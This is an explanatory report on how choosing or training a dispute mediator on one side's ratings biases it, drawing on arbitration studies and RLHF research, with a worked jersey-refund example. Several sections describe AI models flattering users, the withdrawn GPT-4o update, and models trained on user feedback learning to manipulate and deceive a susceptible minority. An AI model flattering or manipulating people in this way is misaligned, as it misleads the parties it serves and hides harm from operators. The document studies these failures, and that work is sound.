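In the largest study of the system, *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues (2026) looked for complainants' lawyers who seemed to choose providers based on where they were likely to win. They trained a language-processing program to extract names, dates and other details from 90,153 English-language decisions issued between 1999 and 2024. They tracked lawyers rather than complainants because a typical complainant files only one case, while the busiest legal representative had handled 2,631.

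In almost half of the disputes with a lawyer, the lawyer had always used the same provider or had strayed only once. Among the rest, the researchers counted lawyers as shopping for a provider if they moved permanently from one to another and their last case before the move was a loss. Of the 218 lawyers who moved permanently, 62 met this test. If results had no effect on when lawyers moved, the share who moved after a loss should roughly match complainants' overall loss rate, which was about 20% in the first year and 8% between 2013 and 2020. That would be between 18 and 44 lawyers, so losing seems to have prompted some of the moves.

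Most of the suspected shopping came from lawyers who kept alternating between providers. For each of them, the researchers built a statistical model that estimated the probability of choosing each provider, based on the parties' locations, the number of addresses and panellists, the provider's recent speed and the lawyer's recent win rate there. The estimated probability rose with the win rate for 169 of 291 lawyers, with an average correlation of 0.35. Suspected shoppers of both kinds had handled 26,977 of the 90,153 disputes, or 30%.

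That figure is better read as an upper limit, because it includes every dispute a suspected lawyer handled, even those where the lawyer chose the provider for its location or speed. The researchers also used the win rate as one of the inputs to their model and then compared the model's estimates with that same win rate, which makes a correlation easier to find. The strength of the cases could matter too, since a lawyer who sends the simplest cases to one provider for convenience will win more often there without having chosen it to win.

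Adjibi and colleagues suggest assigning cases randomly or giving every case three panellists. They found that using three panellists added only about a week. Mueller opposed random assignment because a slow or expensive provider would get as many cases as a good one. He wanted the companies that sell domain names to choose the provider, since their customers include both trademark owners and other registrants. Klerman proposes giving both parties the list of providers and letting each strike an equal number, so that each side removes those most biased against it. According to WIPO, ICANN had not begun its planned review of the procedure as of December 2025.

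### Equal strikes, unequal knowledge

Klerman's proposal relies on an idea that economists developed for disputes between unions and employers. Suppose three arbitrators on a list would award a claimant 40%, 50% and 60% of what she asks for, and each side may strike one. If both sides know this, the claimant strikes the first and the respondent strikes the third, leaving the one who would award 50%. Arbitrators at either extreme get no work unless they move towards the middle. Ashenfelter and colleagues argued in 1992 that this gives arbitrators a reason to remain "statistically exchangeable", meaning it makes little difference which of them hears a case.

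Now suppose that each side still has one strike, but only the respondent knows how the arbitrators tend to rule. He strikes the one who would award 60%, while the claimant strikes a name at random. The other two arbitrators then serve equally often, and the average award falls to 45%.

Egan, Matvos and Seru found this pattern in about 5,000 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers (*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, 2025). Nearly all brokerage contracts require arbitration run by FINRA, the industry's regulator. In a typical large case, a computer draws three random lists of ten candidates, one for each seat on the panel. Since 2007, the investor and the brokerage firm have each been able to strike up to four names from each list. They rank the rest, and the candidate with the best combined ranking gets the seat.

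To measure how arbitrators leaned, the researchers compared the share of the claim each one awarded with the shares others awarded in the same place and period. They adjusted for the allegations, the type of investment, the adviser's record and other features of the case. An arbitrator one standard deviation more favourable to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

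The researchers also had the complete lists of candidates for 536 cases. An arbitrator whose awards were below average was about 50% more likely to be chosen than one whose awards were above average. The strength of the claim can't easily explain this, because the comparison is between candidates for the same case. If investors and firms had been equally good at striking candidates, neither kind of arbitrator should have had an advantage.

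Other results suggest that the firms' advantage comes from knowing how much arbitrators tend to award. Investors who hired lawyers specialising in this kind of arbitration got arbitrators whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators assigned to investors without a lawyer. Before 2007, a party could strike as many names as it liked, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half once FINRA limited strikes to four. Investors receive a report listing each candidate's earlier cases, so they could work out how much each one tends to award. But an investor with one dispute is unlikely to do this, while firms reportedly keep their own lists of arbitrators to strike.

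### How the whole pool drifts

The lists show which candidates firms prefer, but they can't show whether all the candidates have become less generous in order to get work. Egan and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate this. Each arbitrator has an opinion about the fair award but can announce a different one, and she chooses the award that maximises

chance of selection × (fee − θ × distance from the fair award),

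where θ measures how much she dislikes departing from what she thinks is fair. The firm strikes the candidates with the highest awards, and the investor strikes at random.

In the example with three arbitrators, the one who would award 60% never gets hired. If she drops to 49%, the firm will instead strike the colleague who awards 50%, who then has a reason to go lower too. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would all end up at the lowest possible award. They would then be interchangeable but biased toward the firm, so Ashenfelter's test can't establish fairness when only one side is informed.

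Arbitrators' sense of fairness keeps awards from falling that far. Egan and colleagues estimated θ from the 2007 rule change, after which awards rose by about 5 points. Their estimate implies that an arbitrator would move 1 percentage point away from the award she considers fair for an extra $100 of income. In the fitted model, the average award would rise from 53% of the claim to 61% if neither side influenced selection. On an average claim of roughly $750,000, the difference is about $60,000.

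About 60% of this difference comes from firms striking generous arbitrators, and about 40% from the whole pool becoming less generous. An investor who hires an expert can avoid the first loss but not the second, because arbitrators set their awards expecting most investors to strike without knowing who is generous. If every investor were well informed, the pool would not become less generous.

The model also predicts what would happen if FINRA changed its rules:

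| Change | Effect on the average award, in percentage points of the claim |
|---|---|
| Six strikes each instead of four | −6 |
| Fifteen names on the list instead of ten | +3.7 |
| Both changes together | −0.7 |
| Twice the arbitrator's fee | −6 |
| A fee 25% lower | about +1 |

Extra strikes mostly help the better-informed side. A higher fee makes arbitrators more eager to please the firms. FINRA made the first two changes for some lists in 2017, and the model predicts that together they slightly hurt investors. If investors knew as much as firms, more strikes would instead bring awards closer to the middle.

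The evidence that firms pick favourable arbitrators is stronger than the estimate of how far the pool has drifted. Nobody can observe what an arbitrator would award if she had no interest in future work, so the $60,000 estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The researchers did get similar results when they varied the strength of the financial incentive. The estimate also compares awards with what arbitrators believe is fair, which may not be what investors deserve. Roughly 40% of the arbitrators had worked in the securities industry, and their opinions could favour it even without pressure. Random selection would remove the incentive to please firms but would not change those opinions.

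### From arbitrators to language models

An AI mediator can become one-sided in both of these ways. Suppose a marketplace tests five models on old disputes and lets its largest sellers choose which one to use. None of the models changes, but the sellers will probably choose one that rarely gives refunds, just as brokerage firms choose among arbitrators. If the marketplace then trains that model on the sellers' ratings, the model changes, as the pool of arbitrators did. Removing the ratings from the training would stop only the second effect, because the sellers would still have picked the model.

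In the formula for an arbitrator's choice, doubling the fee is like giving ratings more influence over the model during training, and θ is like the training penalty on large changes to the model. A larger penalty should therefore limit the damage from one-sided ratings. But unlike θ, which keeps an arbitrator close to what she considers fair, the penalty keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, which may already have been unfair.

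The comparison is weaker on motives. An arbitrator comes to favor firms because she wants work and can guess what they prefer. A model can develop a similar bias without wanting to be chosen or knowing who is rating it, because training adjusts it. An appeal to professional ethics might restrain an arbitrator, but a similar instruction may have little effect on a model if training keeps rewarding the bias.

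Uninformed people also have more influence through ratings than through strikes. An investor who strikes names at random has no effect on which side arbitrators tend to favour. A buyer who knows nothing about a mediator's record can still give it a low rating after losing, and if the operator trains on that rating, it will shift the model in her favour. Ratings from both sides may therefore counteract each other even when only one side understands the system, provided that both sides respond. A company with thousands of disputes still has one advantage, because it can learn which ratings change the model's behaviour and adjust its own ratings accordingly.

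FINRA has more than 7,000 arbitrators with varying opinions, so an investor may still get a generous one even if the pool as a whole is biased. If a marketplace uses one model for every dispute, any bias would affect all its buyers. A model is much easier to test, though. An operator can give it the same dispute a hundred times with small changes. The operator can also run old cases through the versions from before and after training and compare the refunds, whereas an arbitrator can't decide a case again as she would have before she needed the work.

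Requiring consent from both sides does not always prevent one side from choosing the decision-maker. The American Arbitration Association's opt-in rule for its AI arbitrator gives each party a veto. Two construction companies with experienced lawyers may use that veto well, but a buyer who ticks a box at the checkout does not know how often the marketplace's mediator sides with sellers. The marketplace has the full record, and it could publish how often buyers and sellers win, for each type of dispute and each version of the model. Few buyers would read the figures, but consumer groups and journalists could. If the marketplace expected them to, it would have less to gain from picking a model that favours its sellers.

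## What happens when a model is trained on one party's ratings

One side's ratings shift a mediator further towards that side when the raters feel more strongly and when the developers let the model depart further from its earlier behaviour. A standard formula combines these two factors, and the jersey dispute is small enough to work through by hand.

### From ratings to behaviour

Developers who ask people to choose between two proposals first have to turn the choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each proposal has a score r, and that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

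exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

where exp(x) is the number 2.718 raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives A about 95%. The developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. If people have given numbers, as in the jersey table, the developers can use those as scores.

With the usual penalty for straying from the original model, the training then maximises

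average score − β × distance from the original model.

The distance is the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the new model's proposals, where ln is the natural logarithm. β sets the price of each unit of distance. At the best balance, moving a little probability from one settlement to another gains nothing. This requires score − β × ln(new / original) to be the same for every settlement, and rearranging gives

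new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by their total.

Suppose the original model proposes each of the four settlements 25% of the time, β is 2, and only buyers give ratings. For a full refund without return (A), exp(10/2) is 148.4. The other three settlements give 33.1, 12.2 and 1.6, and the total is about 195. The trained model therefore proposes A 76% of the time. The table shows this result and three others:

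| Source of the ratings | A: full refund, keeps jersey | B: refund after return | C: half refund | D: no refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers only | 76% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| Nine in ten from buyers | 70% | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| Half from each side | 33% | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| Sellers only | 2% | 7% | 11% | 80% |

Training on buyers' ratings alone raises the average rating buyers would give from 5.75 to 9.1 and lowers the average rating sellers would give from 5.0 to 2.6. An operator who surveys only buyers will see only the increase and conclude that the mediator has greatly improved.

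The result is sensitive to β and to how often the original model proposed A. With buyers' ratings, A gets only 36% when β is 10 and more than 99% when β is 0.5. If the original model proposed A 10% of the time and the others 30% each, training with β at 2 would raise A to 51%. The formula assumes that the scores are accurate and that training continues until it reaches the best balance. Real training usually stops sooner and real reward models make mistakes, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what an operator would see.

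### Weights that nobody chose

An operator can survey both sides and still get nearly the same result as if it had surveyed one, because one side may respond much more often. Suppose 45% of buyers and 5% of sellers answer, and the operator trains on the average rating. Nine ratings in ten then come from buyers, which gives them nine times the influence of sellers, although nobody chose that weighting. A's average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and D's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. The trained model proposes A 70% of the time, only 6 percentage points less than if no seller had replied.

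Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose every buyer prefers A to D, every seller prefers D to A, and buyers make 90% of the comparisons. A then wins 90% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a lead of ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points. With β at 2, the trained model will propose A three times as often as D.

If the operator knows how many people on each side received the survey, it can count each seller's rating nine times. This brings A down to 33%. A still leads slightly because buyers rate it 9 points above D, while sellers rate D only 7 points above A. Whether such differences in intensity should count depends on the combination rule. The correction is accurate only if the few sellers who replied resemble those who didn't.

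### Flattery that both sides like

The buyer and the seller want opposite settlements, but both may enjoy hearing that they are right. Suppose the mediator talks to each party privately, and both buyers and sellers give an 8 when told they are in the right and a 6 when told the evidence is mixed. The average ratings are then 8 and 6, whatever each side's response rate. With β at 2, a model that used the two replies equally often before training will give the flattering one 73% of the time afterward. Balancing the two sides' ratings doesn't help, because both sides rate flattery higher.

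People do seem to rate this way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

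The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person the forum had blamed in a quarrel, and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical model. Compared with those who talked to the critical model, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

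A mediator trained on ratings of its private conversations could therefore get better scores while making the parties less willing to settle. Asking the parties whether it was neutral might not reveal the problem, because participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

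These experiments compared flattery with criticism, so they don't show how either compares with neutrality, which a mediator should aim for. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral model in their study of 1,099 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. A single conversation with a flattering model did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral model did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people more contrite, though the two studies also measured different things.

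Users may dislike bluntness more than they enjoy extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to flatter, mildly or strongly. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect and the strongly flattering one 4.47. For satisfaction, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 and the uninstructed one 4.41. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one on respect, satisfaction or trust. Training on such ratings would discourage the accuracy-first style without necessarily producing extreme flattery. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or its tone. If it was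 the tone, a more tactful mediator could avoid much of the drop in ratings.

### One quarrel, told from each side

A model that sides with a user may have different moral standards from the people who judged the case. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a paired test to separate flattery from moral disagreement. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum that had judged the writer not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's point of view. They then asked each model to judge the two versions separately. A model with consistent standards, whatever they are, should not clear the narrator in both versions. The score is the share of pairs in which it does.

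The 11 models tested cleared both tellers in 48% of pairs on average. The rates ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

Two papers from November 2026 used newer models. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models 1,000 pairs each, through both the consumer apps and the interface that developers use to build their own products:

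| Model | Cleared both, developer interface | Cleared both, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The apps add hidden instructions and other features, but Klem and Peters could not determine which of these caused the differences. An operator who builds a mediator on one of these models will add its own instructions, so neither column predicts how the finished mediator would score. In the other paper, Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini cleared both tellers in 25% of pairs without special instructions, 19% when told to put accuracy first, and 63% when told to flatter strongly.

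A low score doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that blames every teller gets a perfect 0% and one that tosses a coin gets 25%. An operator should also count the pairs in which the model blames both tellers. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing its teller did, a model can reasonably clear both tellers. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, although it remained substantial.

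### Advice to one user, mediation between two

Most of this evidence concerns advice to one user, and none of these experiments trained a mediator on the ratings of people in a dispute. Flattery could be less of a problem in mediation. If the mediator tells both parties they are right, neither will want to concede, and they may rate it badly when the talks fail. The parties can also compare what it told them. A shared conversation should help too. Suttle and Lillis thought that hearing both sides largely neutralises sycophancy.

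These protections are weakest when the mediator meets the parties separately, because each conversation then resembles the ones in the experiments. A party that rates the mediator straight after a private conversation can reward flattery before discovering that the other side heard the same thing. An operator that trains on ratings should wait to collect them until the case has settled or failed, although they will then depend more on the outcome.

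### How ratings have changed real models

Developers have trained models on people's preferences for years, and the data favour some flattery. *ELEPHANT* examined answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three public collections of such preferences. It found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

A small preference can have a large effect if β is low. Suppose people choose the flattering answer 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of ln(55/45), or 0.2 points. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that flattered half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterward.

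OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

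This is another case of hidden weights. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 2 points above. If the user ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the flattering answer loses by half a point. If they count equally, it wins by 1 point, even though the scores themselves haven't changed.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they relied on similar feedback. Before a release, the company tries an update on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers had said the new version seemed slightly "off", but good user ratings persuaded the company to launch it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will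 do well on a test that counts them. The operator of a mediator would make the same mistake if it trained the mediator on satisfaction ratings and then used higher satisfaction as evidence that the training had worked.

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have had a 36% chance of seeing none of the susceptible users.

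A mediator could learn to treat people differently without manipulating anyone. A buyer who expects little might rate the four settlements 10, 9, 8 and 6, so she would be fairly content even with no refund. If the operator gives both sides equal weight and β is 2, the formula gives her a 37% chance of being offered no refund, compared with 20% for the original buyer. For this to happen, the reward model only has to predict from her messages that she is easily satisfied. This would be unfair to her, but her rating would not show it.

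### Attempts to fix it

Written instructions are the easiest remedy to try, but have had mixed results. Telling GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first reduced the share of pairs in which it cleared both tellers by only 5 percentage points. *ELEPHANT* reports that models told to be less validating "when it is appropriate" applied the instruction to almost every answer or to almost none. Rewriting users' messages in the third person made the models less comforting but hardly changed their verdicts. GPT-4o cleared both tellers in 35% of pairs instead of 40%, and a large Llama model did so in 68% instead of 67%.

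Retraining can reduce particular habits. The same researchers retrained a small Llama model on pairs of answers, marking the validating answer as better only where people had also validated the user. On new requests for advice, the share of its answers that validated the user fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Similar training to make the model question users' assumptions had almost no effect. That failure matters more for a mediator, which has to notice that "the seller sent the wrong jersey" is an allegation. Two of the retrained versions scored 0% on the paired test, but only because they failed to give a usable verdict on most of the stories.

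Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues wrote in *FIGS* (2026) that no fix at the training stage was yet established, and that even carefully filtered data could produce sycophancy. They tested eight models in long conversations with a simulated user who kept pushing back. The models either gave in or, when told to prioritise accuracy, became cold. *FIGS* therefore scores firmness about facts separately from acknowledgement of feelings, because a test that counts all sympathy as flattery encourages coldness. A mediator needs both, so that it can tell the seller that losing $75 is frustrating without agreeing that the page never mentioned Bryant.

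Another remedy is to change which feedback counts. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues raises doubts about both. Over three weeks, people who regularly talked to a flattering model continued to find it more helpful than others found a neutral one, and felt increasingly understood. When 500 people tried unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. A measure of long-term satisfaction is more useful in mediation if it includes facts such as whether the seller paid and whether the dispute reopened.

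Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad examples. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. An operator that uses a second model to screen its mediator's training data should therefore have people read some of the conversations that pass the screen, especially those in which a party accepted a poor settlement and gave a high rating.

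An instruction to write two opposite perspectives suits mediators better than general chatbots. *ELEPHANT* reports that GPT-4o accepted users' assumptions less often when given this instruction. On posts where the forum had blamed the writer, its acceptance rate fell from 34 points above the human rate to 16 points above. The paper raises the concern that someone seeking advice on a sensitive matter might not want two opposing answers. In a dispute, however, the buyer already knows that the seller disagrees, and setting out his position before responding to hers is an ordinary part of a mediator's job.

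## Rules for combining both parties' ratings

An operator with honest ratings from both the buyer and the seller still needs a rule for combining them into one choice. Different reasonable rules lead to different settlements of the jersey dispute, so averaging the ratings is less neutral than it seems.

### Four rules, one dispute

The sum rule adds the two ratings and picks the settlement with the highest total, and therefore the highest average. The product rule multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement and picks the settlement with the highest product. Since both parties rate "no agreement" at 0, their gains equal their ratings. Economists call this rule Nash bargaining, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes it as a fair and efficient way to divide joint gains. The maximin rule picks the settlement whose lower rating is highest.

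| Settlement | Buyer | Seller | Sum | Product | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full refund, buyer keeps the jersey | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| B: full refund once the buyer returns the jersey | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| C: half refund, buyer keeps the jersey | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |
| D: no refund | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Settlement A has the highest sum of ratings, B has the highest product, and C has the highest minimum, so maximin selects C. A veto removes any settlement that either party rates below a set floor. A floor of 3 removes A, which the seller rates 2, and D, which the buyer rates 1, so the operator needs another rule to choose between B and C. A floor of 5 leaves only C, and a floor of 6 leaves no settlement.

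An operator who thinks the sum favours buyers might give the seller's ratings more weight. If the buyer's weight is w and the seller's is 1 − w, the weighted scores are

A: 2 + 8w, B: 4 + 3w, C: 5, D: 9 − 8w.

With a weighted sum, A and D tie at 5.5 when the buyer's weight, w, is 0.4375. At that weight, B scores about 5.3 and C scores 5. D wins at any lower weight and A at any higher one, so raising w from 0.43 to 0.44 takes the buyer from no refund to a full refund and a free jersey. No weight makes B or C win, so an operator who wants a compromise has to change the rule.

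The compromises lose because a mixture of A and D does better on average. Choosing between them by coin toss gives each party an average of 5.5, compared with 5 under C. Choosing A two times in three and D otherwise gives the buyer an average of 7, the same as under B, and the seller about 4.3 instead of 4.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that some people would take as an argument for the sum. Under the theorem, if a society chooses consistently between risky prospects, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must be maximising a weighted sum of their welfare. Using the sum may suit a company that averages over thousands of disputes, but a buyer who has one dispute and loses the coin toss gains nothing from another buyer's full refund.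 In mediation, the seller can also refuse A, and then the total of 12 is not achieved.

### Is the buyer's 5 the same as the seller's 5?

Suppose the buyer is a harsh rater and gives the four settlements 5, 3.5, 2.5 and 0.5, half her scores in the table. The sum is now highest for D, because the seller's ratings vary more than hers. Maximin switches from C to B. The product is still highest for B, because halving her scores halves every product.

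The sum assumes that one extra point means as much to the buyer as to the seller. Maximin assumes that a 5 from one reflects as much satisfaction as a 5 from the other. The product needs neither assumption, but it depends on what each party would have without a deal. If the seller can stall without losing much and rates "no agreement" at 3, his gains from B, C and D fall to 1, 2 and 6, and A would leave him worse off than no deal. The products are then 7, 10 and 6, so the rule picks C. This rewards the seller for being able to walk away, as bargaining does, but it's hard to defend if he can walk away only because he already has the buyer's money.

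A veto relies on the floor meaning the same thing to everyone. The operator can avoid this by asking each party which settlements they would accept, which requires no scale. None of the four rules accounts for who is in the right or whether one party is accused of wrongdoing.

### When a party exaggerates

Ratings that influence the settlement give the parties a reason to lie, even if nobody fears retaliation. Suppose the buyer reports 10, 3, 1 and 1 instead of 10, 7, 5 and 1, and the seller is honest:

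| Rule | Result with honest ratings | Result when the buyer exaggerates | Buyer's true rating of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | A | 10, unchanged |
| Product | B | A | rises from 7 to 10 |
| Maximin | C | B | rises from 5 to 7 |
| Veto below 3, then sum | B | B | 7, unchanged |

The sum and the veto resist this lie but not others. If the buyer is honest and the seller reports 0, 0, 0 and 10, the sum selects D instead of A. Under the veto, the seller can rate B at 2, which removes it and leaves C. A more extreme lie can also backfire. If the buyer reports 10, 1, 1 and 1, maximin gives her A, but under the veto her ratings and the seller's together remove every settlement, so she gets nothing.

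Exaggeration does the most harm when both parties do it. If each gives 10 to their favourite and 0 to everything else, B and C get 0 from both, and the mediator can't tell that both parties would have tolerated them.

A cleverer rule can't fully solve this because of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which dates from the 1970s. As Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) state it in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a voting rule under which nobody can gain by lying must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

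The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. In the jersey dispute, however, the settlements run in a line from best for the buyer to best for the seller. The operator can therefore set a default, say C, ask each party only for their favourite, and pick the middle one of the three. Neither party can do better by lying, as long as each prefers settlements closer to their true favourite. If the buyer names A and the seller names D, the result is C. If the seller wants to keep a loyal customer and honestly prefers B, the result is B, which both parties prefer to C. The operator should base the default on evidence about the listing, because it becomes the result whenever the parties' favourites are on opposite sides of it.

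### Training that resists strategic ratings

The same conflict between honesty and good results appears in training, where the ratings come from many people. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that under one existing training method, a single strategic rater can make the model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also proved that a method under which nobody can gain by lying may, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of raters (so half with two raters).

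The proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median instead of the average. Since the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the model with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. Under some restrictive assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each person rates more examples. A median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far an extreme report lies from the rest, but it can also leave a minority with little influence. If 55% of the raters are buyers and the two sides want opposite things, the median rater is a buyer, and the sellers' ratings hardly matter. An operator would first have to balance the number of buyers and sellers among the raters.

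Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a blunter remedy, which is to draw one rater at random and do what that person wants. Lying can't help, because anyone drawn gets exactly what they asked for. The team proved that a single trained model can reproduce the average effect of this lottery, or come arbitrarily close. In the jersey dispute, a mediator using this method would propose A half the time and D the other half, never a compromise. The method can also lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something that the majority barely minds. The loss was limited in the four sets of real preferences the team examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

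*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. These schemes suit hired raters better than disputants, because a buyer with $75 at stake could gain more by lying than she would earn from any plausible survey fee.

The operator can also distort the results by choosing who rates what, even when every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used datasets in which the same people had rated many items, and chose which of those ratings a model would learn from. An algorithm used people's past ratings to predict who would score each new item high or low, and assigned raters accordingly. Each person still rated the same number of items, and each item still had the same number of raters. On video clips rated for hazards, with three raters per clip, the share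 that the trained model flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points or fell by 9, depending on which direction the researchers chose. On one set of chatbot conversations, the share flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, though on another it rose only from 0% to 5%.

A marketplace could similarly steer its mediator by asking its angriest sellers to rate full refunds and its most easygoing buyers to rate refusals. Even if equal numbers of buyers and sellers replied, the mediator would learn to refuse refunds. An auditor therefore needs to know who rated which settlements, as well as how many people on each side replied. Liu and colleagues found that making some assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the steering in the video task.

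### What pooled comparisons add up to

Developers often train a reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons without identifying who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the learned scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins when compared with the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

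Suppose buyers and sellers each make half the comparisons in disputes like the one about the jersey. Buyers always prefer A and sellers never do, so A wins half its comparisons. Buyers prefer B to two of its three rivals and sellers prefer it to one, so B also wins half. The same is true of C and D, so the reward model gives all four settlements the same score. A comes first if buyers make slightly more than half the comparisons and D comes first if sellers do, so B and C never come first.

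Numerical ratings would have put A ahead instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard statistical fit to numerical scores recovers their average, which is the sum rule. Asking people to compare two proposals rather than score each one therefore changes the combination rule.

Comparisons lose information about how much people care. The same paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. A mediator could similarly stop offering to carry messages between the parties because most people find this slow, even though a few are too frightened to talk directly.

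Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, though the lie can, surprisingly, produce a compromise. If the buyer and the seller rank the four settlements honestly, all four tie, and a random choice gives the buyer an average of 5.75. If she falsely ranks B, the compromise, above A, B wins outright and she gets 7.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion: raters have no reason to lie in pooled training if their choices are perfectly consistent. The two results assume different uses of the scores. Siththaranjan's team considered a model that searches for the single highest-scoring option, while Wojtowicz's considered one that chooses between two options with probabilities that reflect the raters' votes. Even with the second kind of model, a buyer who would honestly choose A over B only 70% of the time can gain by choosing A every time.

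One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each option, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers that some people had rated for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of test cases, down from 25%. The technique is useful when nobody knows why raters disagree, but a mediation platform can simply record which side each rater was on.

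### Separate scores for each side

Once the operator has recorded the raters' sides, it can train one reward model on buyers' ratings and another on sellers'. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for raters whose groups are unknown. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training on people's ratings.) The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains the reward models and repeats until the groups are stable. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group that the language model currently serves worst and improves the model for that group.

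The first experiment tested a single reward model on two groups of raters simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

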